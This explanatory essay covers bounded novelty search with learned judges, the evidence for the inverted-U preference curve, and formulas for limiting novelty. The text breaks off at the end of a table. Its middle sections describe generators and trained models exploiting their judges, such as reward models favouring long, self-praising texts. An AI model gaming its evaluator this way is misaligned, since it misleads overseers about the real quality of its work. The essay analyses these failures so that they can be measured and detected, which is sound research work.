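# Searching for novelty within the limits people accept: what learned judges can and cannot keep safe

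## What bounded novelty search is and how it could go wrong

Open-ended search is automated search with no fixed final goal, meant to keep producing new and worthwhile things for as long as it runs. Bounded novelty search is a restrained form that rewards the program for finding items unlike those it has already found, but only up to the point where people would stop accepting them. People cannot inspect every item, so engineers usually train or prompt a model, called a learned judge, to predict human evaluations. Its verdicts steer the search or filter what it keeps. Researchers have built such systems for stories, poems and mathematics problems. A run can take thousands of rounds, and the judge matches human opinion only roughly, so the search could end up producing items that the judge accepts but people would not.

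### One cycle of a story generator

Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, built a system that writes short stories about a spy and a politician. Its archive, the stored set of earlier items, is a grid of 100 cells with room for one story in each. One side of the grid runs from romance to horror and the other from happy endings to tragic ones. A single cycle goes like this:

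1. The program picks a stored story at random and puts it into a prompt, and a language model writes a new story along similar lines.
2. A second language model classifies the new story as romance or horror, happy or tragic. How strongly it leans towards each answer fixes the story's cell. If that cell is empty, the archive has nothing of the kind yet, and that is all "novel" means in this system.
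3. The second model also answers yes or no to a question about whether the text is any good and on topic. The probability of "yes" against "no" becomes the quality score.
4. The program keeps the story if the cell is empty or if the score beats that of the story already there. Otherwise it throws the story away.
5. A kept story joins the archive, where a later cycle may pick it as a starting point.

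The system ran for 2,000 of these cycles. Simpler methods tended to produce stories in which the spy stabs the politician to death, while the archive search reached one in which the spy "transformed into the monster and killed everyone".

This is quality-diversity search, which keeps the best item in each of many categories. It is not yet strictly bounded, because an empty category accepts its first story however low the score. For example, a bad horror story with a happy ending gets in if the archive has no other story of that kind. To set a strict limit, a designer adds a minimal criterion, a pass-or-fail test that an item must meet before its novelty counts. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) uses a similar rule to rank language models. It counts a model's novelty score only if the words the model produces for a cue are more closely related to that cue than random words are.

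Newer systems combine the same parts in different ways. *DéjàQ* (2026) applies the grid version to training problems for a language model. In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026), the items are tasks for language models. The program looks up the three most similar tasks in the archive, and a judge model then decides whether the new task differs enough. Here the judge assesses novelty itself, so that an old mathematics problem with new numbers does not count as new.

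### Why search for novelty at all

If the aim is good stories, the obvious plan is to chase the highest score and forget about variety. Bradley and colleagues tried that too, with a version that kept only the 100 best-scoring texts. Human raters gave its output 3.5 on average, against 3.9 for the archive search. (Plain sampling from a fixed prompt, with no search at all, got 4.1, though its texts covered the categories no better. The raters were co-authors and colleagues who did not know which method had produced what, so the numbers are suggestive at best.)

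The classic case for novelty comes from a maze experiment in *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), which evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot from a start to a goal. One version of the search rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal. The harder of the two mazes has dead ends that run close to the goal, and a robot has to move away from the goal to get around them, so this reward trapped the search in the dead ends. It solved the maze in 3 runs out of 40, while picking parents at random solved it in 4. A second version ignored the goal and rewarded robots for finishing where earlier robots had not. It solved the maze in 39 runs out of 40.

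Lehman and Stanley's explanation is that the stepping stones, or intermediate results, that lead to a solution often look nothing like it. A measure of closeness to the solution therefore does not reward them, while a measure of difference at least does not discard them. When Lehman and Stanley introduced the method in 2008, in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, they acknowledged the obvious drawback that once the search has found a solution, nothing pushes it to improve that solution.

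A second experiment in the 2011 paper gets less attention and matters more here. Lehman and Stanley took away two of the maze's walls, so that robots could wander off into empty space. Novelty search now solved the maze in 5 runs out of 100. Outside the walls a robot can always be new by drifting off in a slightly different direction, and it learns nothing about mazes by doing so. The walls had been limiting novelty all along, without anyone having to write the limit down. (The goal-directed search managed only 2 runs out of 100, so this is no argument for going back to fixed objectives.)

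Stories have no equivalent of the maze's outer walls to limit the search. A text can always become more unusual by making less sense, and measures of novelty can score that as highly as invention. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared 8,618 annotations from expert writers with n-gram novelty, which measures how far a text uses word sequences absent from a body of existing text. Novelty and judged creativity generally went together, but about 91% of the expressions in the most novel quarter were not judged creative by the experts. In bounded novelty search, the judge has to set the limits that the walls set in the maze.

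The limit the judge enforces is supposed to follow human taste. Psychologists often describe taste with an inverted-U curve, also called the Wundt curve, in which liking rises with novelty or complexity, peaks and then falls. If taste follows this curve, the search should move towards the peak, and the judge should stop it from going far beyond.

### Novel and learnable

There is also a way to get a limit on novelty out of the definition of open-endedness itself. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended, from the point of view of some observer, if and only if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting item T after seeing the items up to time t, and E for the average over chance. The two conditions are then:

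- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Whatever the observer knows now, something harder to predict is still to come.
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the sequence always makes any given later item easier to predict.

Hughes and colleagues test the definition on a television that shows random noise. Once an observer learns the statistics of the noise, nothing new appears, so the novelty condition fails. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary, unrelated channels, each switch may surprise the observer, but past channels don't help predict the next one, so the learnability condition fails.

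So learnability already rules out a stream of items unrelated to what came before, however surprising each one is. Where the limit falls depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. Its designs are both novel and learnable for a student of aerospace engineering, but a mouse could not learn from them and a superintelligent alien might find nothing new in them. A system whose products people can no longer understand has therefore stopped being open-ended for people, even if it remains so for a more capable observer.

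This is still a weaker limit than acceptance. A reader could learn to predict a series of ever more repellent stories well and want none of them. The definition also doesn't guarantee that anything improves. Zhu and Van Roy (2026) make this objection in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* and propose counting only useful information, meaning the least an agent must know about its environment to earn a given level of reward. In one of their examples, an agent faces infinitely many unrelated slot machines. It can gather information at a steady rate forever, but the useful part grows no faster than the logarithm of time.

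*TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated communities of language-model agents, found something similar in practice. Two of its experimental conditions produced more novel artifacts than the standard one, but the artifacts were simpler and later ones did not build on them. The study attributed the extra novelty to noise.

### When the judge becomes the target

Hughes and colleagues suggest guiding such a search with a "proxy observer", a model inside the system that stands in for the human outside it. A learned judge is one such proxy, and all proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The score agrees with what it is meant to measure on ordinary cases, but optimization also finds cases that raise the score without improving what it is meant to measure.

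*Writing-Zero* (2025) documents this in creative writing. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, often give higher scores to long texts and to texts that end with an explanation or praise of the text itself. A language model trained with a conventional reward model wrote answers about 45% longer than one trained with the paper's alternative, and included seven times as much self-explanation.

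### Three outcomes and how to tell them apart

A search that relies on an imperfect judge could exploit the judge, drift to where the judge is unreliable, or settle. It helps to tie these loose terms to measurements. Suppose researchers pause a story search at ten points and draw 100 newly accepted stories each time. They record the judge's scores and have people who haven't seen those scores rate the same stories. They also measure how far each story is from the archive at that moment, and from the nearest example ever used to train or check the judge.

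A search is exploiting the judge if the judge's scores rise from one pause to the next while the human ratings stay flat or fall. The trend matters because a judge can be badly wrong before any search uses it. For example, *Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the language-model judges of a leading creative-writing benchmark rank AI stories written in one go above short stories from the New Yorker. A search could exploit that error, but the finding is not evidence that one has.

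Bradley and colleagues came closer to showing a generator exploiting its judge. In their spy stories and opinion pieces, the judge's scores mostly tracked human ratings, but the correlation dropped among texts that scored between 0.995 and the maximum of 1. They suspected that the generator had found phrasings that the judge scores highly but people don't like. They may well be right, but a weak correlation within such a narrow range could also have more ordinary causes, and only ratings collected over the course of a run would settle the question.

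The novelty measure can fail in the same way as the judge. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) had people rate sets of five stories for quality and diversity. One training method did relatively worse on diversity with people than with the automated measure, and its stories were also poor, averaging 1.8 for quality on a five-point scale. Perhaps raters give little credit for variety among bad stories. If so, a search can accumulate measured novelty that readers would not recognize.

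Drift means that a growing share of the accepted stories falls where the judge and people disagree, or where the judge has no data. The judge's scores need not rise, and can stay at 0.9 throughout while people's opinions of the same stories vary more and more. The definition includes cases where the judge has no data because a correct judgment there may be luck, which is no reason to rely on the judge. These cases are also harder to measure. When the judge is a general language model working from a prompt, nobody outside its developer can list what it learned from, so researchers have to use distance from the examples they have checked themselves.

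Many projects check their judge only once. *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (2026), a later archive search over creative writing, validated its judge against 300 human annotations and reported a rank correlation of 0.84. *When Stories Evolve* (2026) compared a majority vote of three judges with human labels on 120 held-out stories and found 85.7% accuracy in spotting contradictions. Its judges could also answer "uncertain", and tracking the share of such answers during a search might be an easy way to spot drift early, if that share rises. But even an excellent result from a single check doesn't show how well the judge will do on the stories that the search reaches a thousand cycles later.

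*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) provides direct evidence that reliability on one kind of material does not carry over to another. It tested six language models as judges of how novel research ideas are. In one comparison, the judge that was steadier on ideas written by people was the one whose reliability collapsed on ideas written by machines, which are the kind a search gives it to judge.

Settling means that new items stop moving away from the archive. The size of the archive is a poor guide to this. In *QD-Rec* (2026), which evolves recommendations, the archive grew throughout, but its diversity, measured as the average distance between entries, changed little after about the first 100 evaluations. This is probably because a language model decided whether to admit each new item by comparing it with its nearest neighbours, and an item could differ from those neighbours while still lying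 well inside the region the archive already covered.

Whether settling is bad depends on what the search has found by then. A search that stops with a hundred different stories that readers like has arguably succeeded, but one that stops with a hundred versions of the same story has not, even if readers would accept each version on its own. Telling these cases apart requires both human ratings and a measure of how much the archive varies in the features readers care about. For example, the stories in an archive could have many different settings but all share one plot. *GENIE* (2026) measures the novelty of stories separately for features such as plot and setting, partly because long stories by language models have a reputation for sameness that existing measures do not explain.

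The three outcomes can also occur together, and the grid of spy stories shows how one may lead to another. Once all 100 cells are full, no story can be novel in the system's sense, so the search has settled by construction. The cycle keeps running, but a new story now gets in only by outscoring the one in its cell, so the search selects only for the judge's score. If the winning stories then come from parts of a cell that nobody has checked, the search is also drifting.

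## Do people prefer moderate novelty?

To set limits on a search for novelty, designers need to know where people stop enjoying new things. Those who look to psychology usually find the inverted-U curve, in which liking peaks at moderate novelty. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne made the curve famous in the early 1970s, building on Wilhelm Wundt, who had linked pleasure to moderate levels of arousal in 1874. Many experiments have since produced a curve of this shape, but others have found that liking only rises, only falls or hardly changes. In at least one experiment that found a curve, it fit the group's average but few of its members.

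### Berlyne's theory

Berlyne explained liking by arousal, which is roughly how alert and stirred up a person is. *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity* (Madison and Schiölde, 2017) summarizes his theory: music can please a listener by relieving an unpleasant curiosity, which lowers arousal, or by offering something to explore, which raises arousal moderately. A nursery tune gives most adults nothing to explore, while a piece they can't follow at all arouses curiosity and never relieves it. Liking should therefore peak between these extremes.

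*Less is more* (Tang, Cunningham and Walther, 2025) describes another version of Berlyne's account, with two opposing factors. Liking increases with positive habituation, which roughly means getting used to a thing and processing it easily, and decreases with tedium. A blank white room takes almost no effort to look at, but it is too tedious to enjoy. If a little detail relieves the tedium for little extra effort, and further detail only adds effort, liking will rise and then fall as detail increases.

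A newer explanation replaces arousal with learning. Gold, Pearce and colleagues (2019), in *Predictability and uncertainty in the pleasure of music*, suggest that people enjoy material they can learn from. A listener learns nothing from a fully predictable melody, and a random one has no pattern to learn. Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness in a similar way, requiring both novelty and learnability. The learning explanation also implies that the most enjoyable level of novelty depends on what a person already knows, so two listeners with ordinary taste could disagree about the same melody.

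### Novelty, complexity, familiarity and surprise

The theory covers several properties, and experimenters have varied different ones. Complexity is mostly a property of the item and depends on how many elements it has, how varied they are and how irregularly they fit together. Familiarity depends on the person, who may have heard the piece itself or a lot of music like it. Novelty here means distance from what has come before. A Bach fugue is complex for everyone, but it is familiar and no longer novel to a pianist who has played it for twenty years. A new advertising jingle can be novel and very simple.

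Surprise is easier to define exactly. If a listener (or a model of one) gives the next note a probability p, the surprise of that note is its information content, −log₂ p, measured in bits. Uncertainty is the average surprise expected before the note arrives. It equals the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, summed over all possible next notes.

Suppose eight notes could come next. If all are equally likely, the uncertainty is 3 bits, and whichever note comes carries 3 bits of surprise. Now suppose one note has a probability of 93% and the other seven have 1% each. The uncertainty drops to about 0.6 bits. The expected note carries only 0.1 bits of surprise, but any of the others carries 6.6. So the biggest surprises are possible only when the listener is fairly sure what will come next.

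Even a careful calculation of surprise can differ from what people perceive. In *Preferences for pitch sequence complexity are consistent with an inverted U-shape*, Bellmann, Hoeschele and colleagues (2026) played people rapid sequences of ten tones. Some were random, some repeated a pattern four times before switching to another, and some repeated one pattern throughout. The average information content, a measure of surprise, was 3.5 for the random sequences, 1.9 for the changing patterns and 0.3 for the fixed one. Yet listeners rated the random sequences no less predictable than the changing patterns. Bellmann and colleagues compare this to rain, which seems constant as a whole although nobody can predict when each drop will land.

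### Fifty studies or fifteen?

Researchers disagree about how much support the curve has in music. Chmiel and Schubert (2017), in *Back to the inverted-U for music preference*, reviewed 57 studies spanning 115 years. They classed 50 of them (88%) as compatible with an inverted U, five as mixed and two as incompatible. Two years later, Gold and colleagues cited the same review as a sign that the evidence was mixed, saying that only 15 of the 57 studies had found the curve.

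Both counts can be right, because Chmiel and Schubert were assessing a "segmented" inverted U, which a study can support by finding one piece of the curve. If liking rises with complexity in an experiment that uses only fairly simple tunes, that could be the left side of the curve, and if liking falls in one that uses only difficult modern pieces, that could be the right side. The 15 studies probably found the whole curve, and most of the other 35 probably found a segment.

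It's reasonable to allow for results that show only a segment of the curve, since a study with a narrow range of music couldn't have found the whole curve even if it were real. But then a rising line, a falling line and a hump all fit the theory, which makes it very hard to refute. Little could count against it except a dip in the middle or perhaps a flat line over a wide range.

Suppose people always liked more complex music better. Every well-run study would then find a rising line, and a reviewer who accepted segments of a curve as evidence could class all of these results as compatible with a curve that did not exist. Rival theories also predict the segments. *Influence of Complexity and Gestalt Principles on Aesthetic Preferences for Building Façades* contrasts Berlyne's theory with the formula of the mathematician George Birkhoff, who held that beauty increases with order and decreases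 with complexity. A study in which liking falls steadily as complexity rises supports Birkhoff at least as well as it supports Berlyne.

The theory would become testable if its supporters said in advance where the peak lies. Suppose one study finds that liking is still rising at 3 bits of surprise per note, and another, with similar listeners and music, finds that it is already falling at 2 bits. Those results can't both fit the same curve with a single peak. But this comparison requires both studies to use the same scale, and Gold and colleagues object that even the 15 favourable studies measured complexity in different and arbitrary ways.

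Chmiel and Schubert concede that the data may not fit Berlyne's account of arousal, and they argue mainly against writers who had declared the inverted U defunct. Their count supports that argument, but it does not show that a listener picked at random will like moderately complex music best.

### Three experiments with music

Gold and colleagues ran a stricter test. A computer model of musical expectation, trained on 903 folk songs and chorale melodies, calculated the surprise and uncertainty of every note in 55 real melodies. Forty-three listeners heard the melodies, each about 30 seconds long and played on a synthesized flute, and rated how much they liked them from 1 to 7. The researchers excluded the 18% of trials in which the listener recognized the piece, to avoid confusing familiarity with predictability.

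Liking did follow a curve. Let z be a melody's average surprise, counted in standard deviations above or below the mean of the set. The fitted equation was:

liking = constant − 0.21z − 0.09z²

The squared term bends the line into a hump. The slope is −0.21 − 0.18z, so the peak is at a z of about −1.2. That is well towards the predictable end, so for most of the melodies in the set, more surprise meant less liking. The bend was statistically clear but small. A straight line explained 25.3% of the variation in ratings (a figure that includes differences between listeners), and adding the squared term raised this to 26.3%.

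In a second study, 27 new listeners rated 12 of the melodies, and this time liking peaked at about the average level of surprise. Each study measured surprise relative to its own set of melodies, so the two peaks don't necessarily conflict. However, a different set of melodies would have changed which level of surprise counted as "moderate".

Gold and colleagues acknowledge that they used real pieces of music and left out very simple stimuli, such as scales or a single repeated tone. Their evidence that liking drops is therefore weaker at the simple end than at the complex end. This uncertainty matters less for bounded search, because a limit on novelty relies on the drop at the complex end.

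They also fitted a separate curve to each listener. The squared term was negative, as a hump requires, for 31 of the 43 people in the first study and 23 of the 27 in the second. A negative term is weak evidence about any one person, since about half of the listeners would show one by chance if there were no real curvature. But 54 out of 70 is well above half, so at least some of the individual curves probably do have a hump.

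The effect of surprise on preference also seems to depend on uncertainty. According to a later paper from the same group, *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies*, listeners tend to prefer melodies that either confirm a prediction they were unsure of or violate one they were confident in. A separate team found the same with sequences of chords. A 2024 editorial, *The musical brain, volume II*, calls these "two sweet spots". If that is right, a single novelty score can't locate them, and a melody with middling surprise and middling uncertainty is in neither.

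Madison and Schiölde looked for a peak in liking at moderate complexity and did not find one. Eight musicians first rated the complexity of 80 instrumental excerpts in popular styles, and the researchers chose 40 of them, ten at each of four levels of complexity. Fifteen other people then listened to all 40 every day for about four weeks. Their liking rose with repeated listening, but it did not differ significantly between the levels (p = 0.49), either at the start or as they got to know the music. If anything, they liked the most complex excerpts best. The best predictor of liking was whether a person already listened to similar music.

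The listeners did notice the differences in complexity, because they rated the simplest excerpts as the dullest. The range of complexity may still have been too narrow. Every excerpt came from the researchers' own record collections and had to resemble popular music, and the listeners were keen enough to spend 40 minutes a day on the study. Madison and Schiölde say that a wider range might have revealed an inverted U. That could be true, but a defender of the segmented curve could say the same about any study that found no inverted U.

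The third experiment found humps in two groups' ratings, at different levels of complexity. In *Musicians and non-musicians show different preference profiles for single chords*, Witek, Matthews and colleagues (2023) had 25 musicians and 24 non-musicians rate piano chords from 1 to 5. The chords had four levels of complexity: bare octaves, plain major chords, major chords with added notes, and chords with a strongly dissonant interval.

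Non-musicians liked the plain major chords best, rating them 0.4 points above the chords with added notes and 1.4 points above the dissonant ones. Musicians rated the chords with added notes highest, but only 0.2 points above the plain chords, a difference that was not statistically significant. The groups differed more reliably in how they rated the same chord. Musicians liked the octaves about 0.8 points less than non-musicians did, and the two most complex kinds of chord about 0.5 points more each.

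The study used only four levels, too few to locate either peak exactly. It does show that a limit based on one group's ratings would be wrong for the other. A search that learned from the non-musicians would treat chords with added notes as too novel, even though musicians liked them at least as much as the plain ones.

### When the average describes nobody

Musicians and non-musicians each had a hump as a group. An average can also have a hump when none of the people behind it do. Suppose that two groups of equal size rate items at five levels of complexity. Group A likes simple things and Group B likes complex ones:

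| Complexity level | Group A | Group B | Average, equal groups | Average, A twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 3.65 | 4.03 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 3.65 | 3.27 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 3.00 | 2.33 |

With equal groups, the average is an inverted U that peaks at level 3, even though level 3 is nobody's favourite. Everyone in Group A prefers levels 1 and 2, and everyone in Group B prefers 4 and 5. If Group A is twice as large, the peak moves to level 2, although nobody's taste has changed.

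The hump appears because each group's ratings fall slowly near its favourite and faster further away. If they fell in a straight line (5, 4, 3, 2, 1 for Group A and the reverse for Group B), the average of equal-sized groups would be 3 at every level, and a researcher might conclude that complexity doesn't matter. A researcher could also miss humps that individuals do have, because the average can be nearly flat if their peaks are widely scattered.

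*Liking versus Complexity* (Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier, 2016) reports a real case much like the table. Thirty people rated 144 grey patterns made of circles, squares and other shapes, first for how much they liked them and then for how complex they looked. Average liking rose and then fell with complexity, forming an inverted U. The researchers then used an algorithm to group people with similar liking ratings. They tried two to eight groups, and two fitted best. As complexity rose, liking fell in a group of 20 people (a correlation of −0.79) and rose in the other group of 10 (0.87). The groups largely agreed on which patterns were complex, so the disagreement was about taste.

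A model with two straight lines, one per group, also fitted the ratings much better than a single curve did. That comparison somewhat favors the two-group model, because the algorithm had formed the groups from the same ratings. Sorting people into two groups also hides anyone in between. Güçlütürk and a co-author later noted that another team, working with fractal-like images, had found four patterns of preference. Some people's liking rose, others' fell, some preferred the middle and some had no clear preference.

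The later paper, *Decomposing Complexity Preferences for Music* (Güçlütürk and van Lier, 2019), repeated the analysis with 353 people and 25 song excerpts. The average showed no significant curve. The algorithm again found two groups, with 190 people leaning towards complex songs and 163 towards simple ones. Their nearly equal and opposite slopes largely cancelled out, so the average did not reveal the split. The songs ranged from country to avant-garde classical, so some of these people may have been choosing genres rather than levels of complexity.

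The results of Gold and colleagues suggest that this is only part of the explanation, since most of their listeners individually had curves that bent in the expected direction. Some people's preferences probably peak within the range that researchers usually test and others' don't, in proportions that vary with the material. A judge trained on average ratings can't distinguish these cases. In the example with equal groups, it would learn to give level 3 the top score, and a search that followed it would produce things that everyone finds fairly good but nobody likes best.

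### Liking, popularity and approval

Outside the laboratory, the evidence comes from what people buy, play or fund. Askin and Mauskapf (2017), in *What Makes Popular Culture Popular?*, collected nearly 27,000 songs that appeared on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, between 1958 and 2016. They used software to describe each song by features such as key, tempo and "danceability", then calculated how similar it was to other songs. After allowing for factors such as genre and the artist's fame, they found that highly typical songs did worse on the chart, while songs that differed somewhat from their peers were more likely to reach the top.

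A later analysis covered 14,248 songs from the same chart, from 1974 to 2013. It measured how far each song was from the average of its genre and year, once for sound and once for lyrics. The songs that stayed on the chart longest were moderately unusual in both. A song's time on the chart did not correlate with how likely the song was to have influenced later music, judged by whether later songs came to resemble it.

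Both results look like the inverted U, but liking is one person's response to one item, while popularity adds up the choices of many people, who can only choose what they come across and who often copy each other. Askin and Mauskapf cite experiments with an artificial music market in which social influence had an outsized effect on which songs people downloaded. A song that differs a little from its rivals may do well because it stands out in a crowded market, even if no listener prefers novelty.

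Every song in these data had also made the chart. Most of the strangest recordings of those years never did, so we can learn little from these data about how strange a song can be before the public rejects it. A designer who wants to find that limit would learn more from the songs that are missing.

Expert approval also differs because experts are supposed to judge whether something meets a standard. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, which gave 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field.

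Random assignment rules out the possibility that harsh evaluators chose the novel proposals, but those proposals may still have been worse in other ways, since nobody can assign novelty at random. Some of the penalty may have been a fair judgment that an untried idea is likely to fail, and some may have been bias. A judge trained on such scores would learn both. That is a serious problem if the search is meant to find new research ideas, but less serious if it is meant to filter out ideas that won't work.

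Attention is another measure, and it can differ from liking in the same people. In the experiment by Bellmann and colleagues, 32 people walked around a marked circle in which standing on a mat could set off a sequence of tones. They spent significantly more time per visit with patterns that changed every four repetitions (6.3 seconds on average) than with random (6.1) or fixed (5.5) sequences, although the averages were close. When they later rated the sequences, their liking did not differ between the three types.

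In a similar test, twelve budgerigars also spent more time with the changing patterns than with the other two, but they spent the most time with silence. Bellmann and colleagues point out that people can be drawn to something they don't find pleasant, such as a horror film. An engineer who trains a judge on viewing time may therefore find a peak that doesn't appear in the ratings.

None of these studies asked people whether they would accept an item, which is the most important information for a bounded search. A reader might give a story 3 out of 7 and still be happy for a website to publish it, or enjoy a story and still think it unfit for a children's magazine. As novelty increases, acceptance could therefore stay high well past the point where liking peaks, or end before that point.

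### The debate since 2024

Researchers still disagree about whether the inverted U is an established fact. Berquet, Aleem and Grzywacz (2024), in *A Fisher Information Theory of Aesthetic Preference for Complexity*, assume that people prefer moderate complexity and try to explain why. They propose that people like stimuli whose complexity is informative about the environment they live in. In the same year, *Stimulus Complexity Can Enhance Art Appreciation* described the relationship between complexity and liking as a key debate, with some studies finding that liking falls with complexity, others that it rises, and others that it follows an inverted U.

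New experiments have not settled the matter. *The association between liking, learning and creativity in music* (Zioga, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) used an invented musical grammar to avoid the old problem of participants having heard similar music before. Forty non-musicians practised the grammar over several days and then judged whether the last note of unfamiliar melodies was pleasant. They were more likely to call a note pleasant if it had an intermediate probability.

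In this test, the grammar made some final notes likely, allowed others but made them unlikely, and never allowed the rest in that position. The design suggests that the "intermediate" notes were the unlikely but allowed ones. If so, the drop after the peak came from notes that broke the grammar. That would be evidence that people dislike broken rules, which is a narrower claim than that they dislike high novelty.

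Participants' taste also varied with their creativity, even though they had all received the same training. They composed short pieces in the same grammar, and expert musicians rated how creative the pieces were. People with more creative pieces preferred notes of intermediate probability, while people with less creative pieces preferred the most probable notes.

In *Individual Differences in Perceived Complexity, Visual Discomfort, and Preference for Images*, Spehar and Wilde (2026) had 89 people rate images that ranged from complex to relatively smooth. Preference rose as the images went from the most complex to an intermediate level, then stayed about the same as they became simpler still. This is half of an inverted U, because people showed no sign of disliking too little complexity, at least within this set of images.

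Tang and colleagues found a slight preference for images that take less effort to process. They used more than 1,000 people's enjoyment ratings of 4,914 photographs, and estimated the effort by counting how many units in an image-recognition network became active for each photograph. This count had a correlation of −0.16 with enjoyment. In brain scans of four people looking at the photographs, activity in several visual areas also correlated negatively with enjoyment, at about −0.1 in the strongest case. These effects are too weak to predict whether someone will like a particular picture. Tang and colleagues also tested only for a steady trend, not for a peak at moderate effort, so very simple images may still be as dull as Berlyne's theory implies.

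### What an engineer can assume about the curve

We can reasonably assume that most people's liking will fall if a search pushes complexity or unpredictability far enough. This fall is the best-supported part of the curve, appearing in the melodies of Gold and colleagues, in both groups of Witek and colleagues and in the images of Spehar and Wilde. It isn't universal, since a third of the people in the 2016 study of grey patterns liked the most complex ones best. They might like patterns less at some higher level of complexity, but an engineer shouldn't assume so without evidence.

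We cannot assume from this evidence that preference peaks in the middle of whatever scale the search uses. In the first study by Gold and colleagues, the peak was near the predictable end, and for chords it depended on musical training. There may also be no single peak, either because surprise and uncertainty interact or because the audience contains groups with opposite tastes.

Applying the curve to stories or research ideas is a further extrapolation. The laboratory studies mostly varied how complex or surprising a melody, chord or image was, while a search measures how different an item is from those in its archive. In the spy-story system, a very plain story counts as novel if its cell is empty. Readers might still find it dull, which would be consistent with Berlyne's theory.

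An engineer who wants to rely on a curve should therefore measure it. A small study could use items at five or more levels of the search's own novelty score, including some duller and some much stranger than anything the search has yet produced. Each person in a sample of the intended audience would rate items at every level. The engineer should ask separately whether people like an item and whether they would accept it, and should look at each person's answers before averaging them.

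Suppose that people accept anything they rate 3.5 or higher. In the table, Group A then accepts levels 1 to 3 and Group B accepts levels 3 to 5. A search that must satisfy everyone can only use level 3, while a search that serves each group separately can use all five levels and give both groups their favourites. The average curve is the same in either case, so the engineer can't use it to choose between the two searches.

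If there is no time to measure anything, it is probably safer to use the curve as a ceiling than as a target. A ceiling rejects items beyond some level of novelty and leaves the search free below it, so it relies only on the falling side of the curve. Setting that level still requires some human ratings, but a small error affects only items near the limit. A target pulls every item towards a peak whose position is a guess, so an error there affects everything the search makes.

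## How a limit on novelty is written into a search

A novelty score has no upper limit of its own, so a designer who wants to stop a search from going too far has to add one. The four common ways to do this are a hump-shaped reward, a minimal criterion, a weighted sum of novelty and quality, and a gate that rewards diversity only above a quality threshold. These methods can pick different winners from the same three candidates.

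### Measuring novelty

The basic score, which comes from Lehman and Stanley, is the average distance from a new item to its k nearest neighbours among earlier items:

n(x) = (1/k) × [d(x, μ₁) + d(x, μ₂) + … + d(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the nearest earlier item, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on. Lehman and Stanley looked for neighbours in the archive and in the current population. An item that scored above a set threshold joined the archive permanently. The designer has to find a good value of k by experiment and choose a distance d that suits the material. For maze robots, d can be the distance between the points where two robots stopped.

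For stories, suppose a program describes each one with two numbers between 0 and 1. The first says how close the story is to horror rather than romance, and the second how tragic it is. The archive holds three gentle romances, at (0.1, 0.1), (0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3), and one tragic horror story at (0.9, 0.8). Two new stories arrive, and k is 3:

| New story | Distance to the three romances | Distance to the horror story | Average of the three nearest |
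|---|---|---|---|
| Romance at (0.2, 0.2) | 0.14, 0.10, 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
| Horror at (0.8, 0.8) | 0.99, 0.92, 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.63 |

With k set to 1, both stories would score 0.10, because each has one very close neighbour. Averaging over three neighbours gives the horror story a higher score than the romance, because it has far fewer close neighbours.

The score also changes as the archive grows. Against the original four stories, a new one at (0.9, 0.9) would score 0.72. If two more horror stories, at (0.8, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.9), are added to the archive first, the same story scores only 0.11. This keeps the search from returning to the kinds of stories it has already found, but a fixed limit on the score will then allow different stories at different points in the search.

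Novelty can be measured by distance or in other ways, such as prediction error, and the results can disagree completely. Canaan, Menzel and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Game-based Metrics for Computational Co-Creativity*, give an example with an archive of four points: (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9). A new point at (10, 100) is about 91 units from its nearest neighbour, so it is extremely novel by distance. But all five points lie on the curve y = x², so a model that had learned the curve would predict the new point exactly, and its novelty measured by prediction error would be zero.

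### A hump-shaped reward

The most direct way to limit novelty is to build the inverted-U curve into the reward. Rob Saunders and John Gero did this for what they called curious design agents. *A Curious Design Agent*, their 2001 paper, presents one that searches through the patterns a simulated Spirograph can draw. Wu (2015), in *Computational Curiosity*, explains how the agents work. Each agent keeps a map of the forms it has met often enough to learn, scores a new pattern by how untypical it is of that map, and converts this novelty score n into interest H:

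H(n) = R(n) − P(n)

R(n) = R_max / (1 + exp(−ρ_R (n − R_min)))

P(n) = P_max / (1 + exp(−ρ_P (n − P_min)))

R is a reward that climbs in an S-shape from zero to R_max and is halfway there when n equals R_min. P is a penalty with the same shape that sets in at a higher n, around P_min. The two ρ terms set how steeply the curves climb. Interest is high where the reward has risen and the penalty has not.

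To see the hump, set both maximums to 1, both slopes to 10, R_min to 0.3 and P_min to 0.7:

H(n) = 1/(1 + exp(−10(n − 0.3))) − 1/(1 + exp(−10(n − 0.7)))

| Novelty n | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest H(n) | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.12 |

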